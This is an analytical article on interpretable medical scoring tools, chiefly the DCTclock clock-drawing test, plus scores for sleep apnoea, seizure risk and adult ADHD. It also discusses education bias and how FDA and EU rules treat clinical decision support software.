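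But the clock researchers tested little between short models with at most 20 features and black boxes with hundreds. They did not try an additive model like the one that matched a random forest on the pneumonia data. The closest was their logistic regression, a weighted sum with no limit on the number of features. It had an AUC of 0.88 for memory impairment, 0.85 for vascular disorders and 0.91 for Parkinson's disease, where it tied with the best black box. A model of that kind would need the pen and a computer, so a doctor could not check every input by eye or do the sum by hand. An expert could still read it line by line and look for mistakes like the one about asthma.

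## Tools built to such criteria, and the rules they meet

The clock researchers turned their work into a commercial product, DCTclock, in which software does all the measuring and arithmetic. The paper *DCTclock* (Souillard-Mandar, Penney and colleagues, 2021) describes how they built and tested it. Five of the six authors had founded or worked for the company that developed the product or Linus Health, which bought that company.

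### From pen strokes to one number

In the research version, people had to check the software's labels for digit and hand strokes before it could measure anything. For the product, the team trained a neural network to recognise the parts of a clock, using their own labelled drawings and MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. A set of rules tries out groups of strokes that are close together in space and time, and the network estimates how likely each group is to be a particular symbol.

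The network is a black box, but its labels are easy to check because anyone can see whether the strokes labelled as a 7 form a 7. However, the paper gives no accuracy figure for the labels, and every later measurement depends on them.

The software then measures the finished drawing and the way the patient made it. The team removed variables that clinicians found opaque. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues describe the resulting loss of accuracy as small but don't give a figure for the product itself. They refer to the 2015 clock experiment, in which limiting the inputs to the simplest features lowered the best AUC by 0.06 to 0.10.

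The remaining measurements fall into four groups. The table gives one example from each, with the median for the command clock.

| Group | Example | Unimpaired | Impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing efficiency | Size of the clock face | 80 mm | 64 mm |
| Information processing | Longest pause | 4.5 s | 6.9 s |
| Simple and complex motor | Share of the time with the pen on the paper | 41% | 38% |
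| Spatial reasoning | Placement of the parts (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.52 |

For each group and each clock, a logistic regression learned the weighted sum that best separates impaired from unimpaired people. Another regression combines the eight resulting composite scores into a total from 0 to 100, where higher is better. A total below 60 counts as impaired, and one between 60 and 75 as indeterminate. The researchers chose 60 because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on the training data, and 75 to match a score of 28 on the Mini-Mental State Examination.

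### How accurate DCTclock is

The data came from 1,833 people aged 55 or over, of whom 791 were impaired patients at Lahey Hospital and 1,042 were unimpaired participants in the Framingham study. The researchers trained the model on about half of them and tested it on the other half. Among the 591 people in the test half who had also taken the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) within 18 months, DCTclock had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the MMSE (p = 0.029). At the cut-off of 60, DCTclock had a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.90. At its own best cut-off, the MMSE had the same specificity and a sensitivity of 0.67.

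Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 50 are impaired. DCTclock would find 37 of the impaired people. It would also flag 95 of the 950 healthy people, so only 28 per cent of those flagged would be impaired. The Mini-Mental State Examination would find three or four fewer impaired people with the same number of false alarms.

The indeterminate band adds to the clinic's work. A quarter of the unimpaired people in the study scored below 72, and a tenth scored below 60 (a specificity of 0.90). In the imaginary clinic, at least 140 healthy people would therefore have an indeterminate result, in addition to the 95 false alarms. The clinic would have to decide whether to examine them, retest them later or send them home.

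These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers excluded 581 Framingham participants because the technician who examined them suspected some impairment, which removed many of the people who are hardest to classify. The healthy and impaired groups also came from different institutions, as in the 2015 experiment. However, the long gap between the two tests may have put the Mini-Mental State Examination at a disadvantage.

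Early illness is harder to detect than dementia. The median total was 15 for people with probable Alzheimer's disease and 48.5 for those with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, the stage before dementia in which memory is the main problem. A quarter of those with mild impairment scored above 68, so the test would not have classified them as impaired.

### What happened to the three criteria

DCTclock is not simple to compute. The paper lists 21 measurements for each clock, 42 in all, more than twice the limit of 20 features that the clock researchers had set. The paper explains each measurement and gives its typical values but does not give the weights, so a doctor could not redo the sum even with a calculator.

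The eight composite scores are meant to keep the result understandable. A doctor who sees a low total can find that "information processing" on the copy clock is the lowest of the eight, and then that the patient made several long pauses. This is easier than reading 42 numbers, but the scores measure less than their names suggest. Each regression was trained to separate impaired people from healthy ones, so a low "spatial reasoning" score means that the clock's layout resembles that of clocks drawn by impaired patients. The researchers compared the total with other cognitive tests, but they would have to compare the "spatial reasoning" score with tests of that ability to show that it measures spatial reasoning.

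One measurement appears under two names. The information processing group includes the share of time the pen is off the paper, and the motor group includes the share it is on the paper. The two always add up to 100 per cent. If both have some weight, a patient who stops to think may get a lower motor score despite having no trouble moving the pen.

Some of the measurements are still easy to check. The software can replay the drawing, and the researchers chose measurements that make sense to someone who looks at the clock or watches the replay. A clinician can measure the width of the clock face with a ruler and see a seven-second pause in the replay. The pen's speed at the end of the circle and the smoothness of its path are much harder to judge.

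A doctor used to scoring clocks by hand may also find the usual checks missing. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues found negligible overlap between their measurements and the items in eight traditional scoring systems. They present this as a strength, since the new measurements contain information that the old ones lack. But the nine-line score has a line for a missing clock hand, while the listed measurements reflect one only indirectly, for example through the number of strokes.

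### DCTclock in other patients

Linus Health now offers DCTclock as part of a longer test, the Digital Clock and Recall, in which the patient must also remember three words. According to *Streamlining eligibility assessment for Alzheimer's disease-modifying therapies*, the patient draws on an iPad with a stylus, and an assistant without specialised training can give the test in three minutes. The original researchers chose a pen over a tablet so that patients would draw as they normally do, and the 2021 cut-offs come from drawings on paper.

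Jagannathan, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Digital clock assessment in South Asian setting*, tried the iPad version on 303 adults aged 50 or over in Delhi and Chennai. The tests produced usable data in 99.3 per cent of cases, while 47 people declined or were unable to draw the clock in the paper Mini-Cog. The researchers classified 51 people as impaired, based on the Mini-Cog.

Measured against the Mini-Cog, DCTclock had an AUC of only 0.669 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.580 to 0.758). The best cut-off was about 37, instead of the usual 60. At that level the test flagged 68 per cent of the people the Mini-Cog classified as impaired and cleared 64 per cent of the others. About 42 per cent of the participants scored below 38, although only two of the 303 had reported memory concerns or took medicine for memory. A cut-off of 60 would have flagged even more.

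The Mini-Cog, a brief screening test, can also be wrong, so the low AUC does not prove that DCTclock was wrong whenever the two disagreed. But a clinic in Chennai that adopted the American cut-off would refer a very large share of its older patients. Jagannathan and colleagues refer to 60 and 75 as US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thresholds, although the 2021 paper shows that the developers chose them from their own data. In that dataset, 96 per cent of the people were white and half were college graduates.

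*Performance of Older Adults on the Digital Clock and Recall Test* reports that, among 114 American primary care patients, both the full test and its clock part alone distinguished those with a low score on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment from the others. The Montreal test also includes a clock drawing, so some agreement is likely.

Linus Health's software also recommends next steps to the doctor. For *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations*, experts rated how appropriate each recommendation was, and the researchers calculated how closely the ratings agreed. Such a study can show whether the advice is sensible, but not whether a family doctor would notice that a piece of advice rests on a mislabelled stroke.

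### A five-line score for sleep apnoea

Other teams kept the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. Doctors at the sleep laboratory of Massachusetts General Hospital asked Ustun and Rudin for a score to detect obstructive sleep apnoea, a condition in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. They set three conditions:

- a false alarm rate of at most 20 per cent
- at most five features, so that other doctors could understand the score quickly
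- points that agree with known risk factors, so that high blood pressure, for example, could never lower a patient's risk

The researchers trained SLIM on 1,922 patient records with 33 yes-or-no features. It produced this score, which predicts sleep apnoea if the total is above 1:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | +4 |
| High blood pressure | +4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | +2 |
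| Body mass index of 40 or more | +2 |
| Female | −6 |

In cross-validation, the score detected 61.4 per cent of the people with sleep apnoea and gave a false alarm for 20.9 per cent of the others. This false alarm rate was slightly over the doctors' limit, although the score had met the limit on the training data. In one of the ten test parts, the rate was 30.4 per cent. A limit built into the training can therefore be exceeded in new patients.

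| Method | Features | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 | 61.4% | 20.9% |
| Elastic Net | 3 | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Lasso | 3 | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Ridge regression | 30 | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 33 | 64.3% | 20.8% |

Elastic Net and Lasso were the only other methods that met all the conditions, and both missed more cases. Ridge regression and the support vector machine used nearly all the features and found only three to five more of every hundred patients with sleep apnoea. Simplicity reduced performance less here than in the clock experiment, probably because the raw data were simple facts from a medical record, with no pen recordings to discard.

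The doctors restated the score as a rule. By their account, it predicts sleep apnoea in a man if he is at least 60, has high blood pressure, or has a body mass index of at least 30. It predicts sleep apnoea in a woman if her body mass index is at least 40 and she is at least 60 or has high blood pressure.

The rule for women is wrong. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 27 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the score flags her, but the rule does not. The score's five lines allow only 24 kinds of patient (two age groups, two blood pressure groups, three weight groups and two sexes), and the score and the rule give different results for two of them. Even a very short summary of a model, written by people who know the model well, can be wrong. The mistake is easy to find because anyone can check all 24 cases on one sheet of paper, which would be impossible with DCTclock.

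The score's usefulness for screening depends heavily on how common sleep apnoea is where doctors use it. In the sleep laboratory's records, 76.9 per cent of patients had the condition. Among such patients, 91 per cent of those the score flags have sleep apnoea, but 62 per cent of those it does not flag also have it, so a negative result is no reason to skip the sleep study. If one person in ten had sleep apnoea and the score's sensitivity and specificity were unchanged, only a quarter of those flagged would have it.

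### Seizures and adult ADHD

Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) used RiskSLIM, the successor to SLIM, in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. Many seizures in seriously ill patients cause no visible movement, and only continuous EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, can detect them. Hospitals lack the equipment and staff to monitor everyone, so they need to know who is most at risk.

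The score, called 2HELPS2B, has six items, and the name helps doctors to remember them. Five are worth one point: a repeating pattern faster than 2 Hz, isolated epileptic-looking discharges, certain repeating patterns mainly on one side of the brain or separately on both, extra fast or sharp activity on top of a pattern, and an earlier seizure. The sixth, brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be the start of a seizure, is worth two. If s is the total, the risk of a seizure is

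1 / (1 + e^(3 − s)).

A patient with an earlier seizure and isolated discharges scores 2, which means a risk of 27 per cent. A total of 0 means a risk of 5 per cent, and a total of 3 means 50 per cent. Doctors need only a small table of these percentages, not the formula.

The researchers developed the score on 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients, and it had an AUC of 0.82. They tested it on 2,111 other patients in 2020 and, based on the results, suggested recording for one hour if the total is 0, 12 hours if it is 1, and at least 24 hours if it is higher. The score therefore guides how a scarce machine is shared out, and it has been tested on new patients, which the nine-line clock score has not yet been.

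2HELPS2B is very simple to compute, but someone trained to read EEGs has to supply five of its six items. A nurse can add up the points but can't check whether a discharge on the screen looks epileptic. How easy the score is to check therefore depends on whether the person checking it has that training.

Ustun, Adler and colleagues (2017) describe a screening tool for adult ADHD in *The World Health Organization Adult Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Self-Report Screening Scale for DSM-5*. They developed it from a questionnaire with 29 questions, using RiskSLIM to select six and assign whole-number points to the answers, which range from "never" to "very often". The questions ask, for example, how often people put things off until the last minute or leave their seat in meetings.

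The data came from 337 people in two American surveys, who also had a diagnostic interview. The researchers estimated that 8.2 per cent of adults in the population had ADHD. After they adjusted for this, the scale had a sensitivity of 91.4 per cent and a specificity of 96.0 per cent, and about two thirds of the people it flagged had ADHD.

They then tested it on 300 other people, some of them patients at a specialist ADHD clinic and the rest a comparison group from primary care. Sensitivity was almost the same, at 91.9 per cent, but specificity fell to 74.0 per cent and the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.83. Many people who come to such a clinic without having ADHD presumably have other problems that affect their concentration, which makes them harder to tell apart from people who have it.

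Anyone can understand the six questions and add up the points. But a doctor has no drawing to look at, and can only check how often a patient leaves meetings by asking relatives or colleagues. Understandable questions also make it easier for a patient who wants a prescription to see which answers lead to a high score, a disadvantage that clock drawing hardly shares.

### Schooling

The three clock criteria don't require a model to work equally well for different groups of people. In *FaIRClocks*, Zhang, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023) used a network to reduce each clock drawing to ten numbers. They trained classifiers on these numbers to predict results on other cognitive tests, then compared their performance on people with at most eight years of schooling and on everyone else. The classifiers treated little schooling as a sign of impairment, and wrongly flagged as impaired every unimpaired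 person in the less educated group.

The researchers corrected this by giving some people's drawings more weight in training, after which the classifiers performed equally well in both groups. The Indian study of DCTclock found a similar pattern in the scores themselves, which were markedly lower in people who had not gone beyond high school. Scores for information processing and spatial reasoning differed most, while motor scores hardly varied with education.

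A score that meets all three criteria can have the same fault. Suppose a woman who left school at ten spaces the numbers unevenly on both clocks and takes 70 seconds over the first. On the nine-line score she has 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 fault points, enough for a flag, although every number is present and both hands are set correctly. Her doctor can see exactly why the score flagged her but can't learn from the card how often healthy people with little schooling draw clocks like this.

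A short score is at least easy to adjust. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment adds a point for people with 12 years of schooling or less, and a clock score could subtract a fault point in the same way. The woman would then have five fault points and pass. But people with less schooling have a higher risk of dementia, so the adjustment would also hide some real cases. To choose its size, researchers would need drawings from many people with little schooling whose diagnosis they know.

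### When software counts as a medical device

US law gives developers a reason to make a model's reasoning visible. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not regulate it as one. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. The agency issued the guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Such guidance is not binding, but developers plan around it.

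Software has to meet four criteria to stay outside the definition:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a system that takes measurements of the body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
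- The professional can "independently review the basis" for the recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on them.

The last criterion is the legal counterpart of the clock researchers' requirements. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. They should list the inputs and explain how to obtain them and why they matter. They should also summarise how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in validation studies, and identify any groups of patients in whom it is untested or unreliable. For each patient, the software should flag missing or unexpected values.

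The request for information about patient groups covers something the clock criteria omit. A developer who followed it for DCTclock would have to say that the cut-off of 60 was based on data from mostly white, well-educated people, and a doctor in a poorer district could take that into account.

In other respects the FDA asks for less. It sets no limit on the number of features and accepts machine learning if the developer explains the approach. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up examinations after a mammogram does not meet the requirements. The developer had trained it on 100,000 cases, but doctors could not see which inputs it used, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables had most influenced a recommendation. A developer might meet the last of these requirements by adding a post-hoc explanation to a black box. But the FDA also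 says it helps doctors to see how the logic applied to the individual patient, and a short score shows this directly.

### A pen signal and a typed answer

DCTclock would probably be regulated as a device even if its score were as short as the nine-line one. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, and the first excludes programs that analyse a signal or pattern, however clearly they explain the result. The FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal, such as an electrocardiogram trace or repeated readings from a glucose monitor. A pen that records its position every 12 milliseconds to assess thinking fits this description well. The guidance does not mention clock drawings, but it lists as a device a program that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough, which is a similar use of recorded behaviour.

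Photographing the finished clock would probably not help, because the FDA counts a picture as a medical image if it was taken for a medical purpose or if software analyses it for one.

If the doctor looks at the clock and types in nine answers, the software only adds up points. It is then analysing medical information, and the first criterion no longer prevents it from escaping regulation. The guidance makes the same distinction in radiology. A program that drafts a summary of a radiologist's written findings can escape regulation, but one that produces the findings from the image can't. Whether the nine-line score is a medical device may therefore depend on whether the doctor or the software reads the clock.

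The wording of the result matters too. A program that gives a definite diagnosis replaces the doctor's judgement, and in general the FDA also objects to software that gives a single specific answer. But if only one option makes clinical sense and the other criteria are met, the agency does not intend to enforce the rules. Its examples include a program that recommends either conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon for long-standing back pain. By analogy, "consider a full memory assessment" would be a safer output for a clock score than "memory impairment". The sleep apnoea score's instruction to predict that the patient has the disease would need similar rewording in an app.

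Products that do count as devices must meet different requirements. The federal rule for DCTclock's category, the eCFR's *Computerized cognitive assessment aid*, places these products in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. Makers must describe their algorithms in detail in their technical specifications. The label must report accuracy figures if they exist, explain how the maker chose the cut-offs, and warn that the product doesn't establish whether a person has a disease. It doesn't have to show the doctor how the software arrived at a particular patient's score. The law thus requires more openness towards doctors from software it leaves unregulated than from regulated software, for which the maker's testing and paperwork replace the doctor's own review.

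Most products in this category are also exempt from premarket notification, in which the maker submits evidence to the FDA before selling a device. The exemption does not cover a product that uses the patient's hand movements, or what the patient sees or hears, to assess a specific disease. A clock drawing test uses hand movements, so it is exempt only if the maker does not market it for assessing a specific disease.

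Souillard-Mandar and colleagues and the Indian researchers call DCTclock "FDA-cleared", which normally means that the FDA has reviewed a premarket notification. More recent papers call the longer test that contains it "FDA-listed". AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* (2018), the product's entry in a government database, classifies it as "Computerized Cognitive Assessment Aid, Exempt" and shows no premarket submission number. "Listed" therefore seems the safer word, and a clinic should not take "cleared" to mean that the FDA has checked the accuracy figures.

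### Too little time to check

The FDA also considers how much time the doctor has. It does not accept that a doctor can independently review advice for a critical, urgent decision, because people rely more on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. The 2022 guidance treated urgency under the third criterion. The FDA has since moved it to the fourth without changing its overall approach, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A commentary in the National Law Review pointed out that the text of 6 January still mentioned urgency under the third criterion in at least one place. The corrected version of 29 January removed that mention.

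Covington also points out that the FDA has not defined a "time-critical" decision, though its examples give some idea. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can stay outside device regulation, but the same software becomes a device if it predicts an event within 24 hours. The FDA also counts a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical, although the admission might be weeks away.

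Screening for memory problems is rarely urgent, so a clock score should pass this test. An app for 2HELPS2B is a harder case. The doctor types in findings that a specialist has already made, and the app helps decide how long to keep recording the EEG. That decision can wait an hour, but not a week. The FDA treats a stroke score based on a radiologist's report as a device because it guides urgent treatment, and it might treat the seizure score the same way.

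The FDA gives a simple checklist no credit for being easy to review if it is part of urgent software. This fits badly with the reason for making scores simple. Doctors want few features and easy sums because they have so little time, and a six-item checklist is most valuable in an emergency. The FDA's caution is still understandable, since a doctor who has time to repeat a ten-second sum may not have time to ask whether the inputs are right.

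### European rules

European law regulates medical software even if a doctor can follow its reasoning. The journalist Ross Law (2024) reports in *Linus Health lands EU MDR certification for cognitive impairment screening tool* that Linus Health obtained a Class IIa certificate under the EU's Medical Device Regulation for its Core Cognitive Evaluation, which combines the Digital Clock and Recall with questions about health and habits. Class IIa devices need an assessment by an independent body. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies medical devices that use AI and need such an assessment as high-risk systems, so these already regulated products must also make their reasoning clear.

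Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that users can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the data it needs, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and ignore or override the result.

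Neither article limits the number of features or requires inputs that a doctor can check by eye. A maker could probably comply by providing DCTclock's eight composite scores, a replay of the drawing and good instructions. The duty to report on particular groups would be directly relevant to the problem with schooling, if the maker has tested enough people with little education to have results to report.

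Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these articles apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028. Neither article would apply to the nine-line score on a printed card, because the Act covers only machine-based systems.
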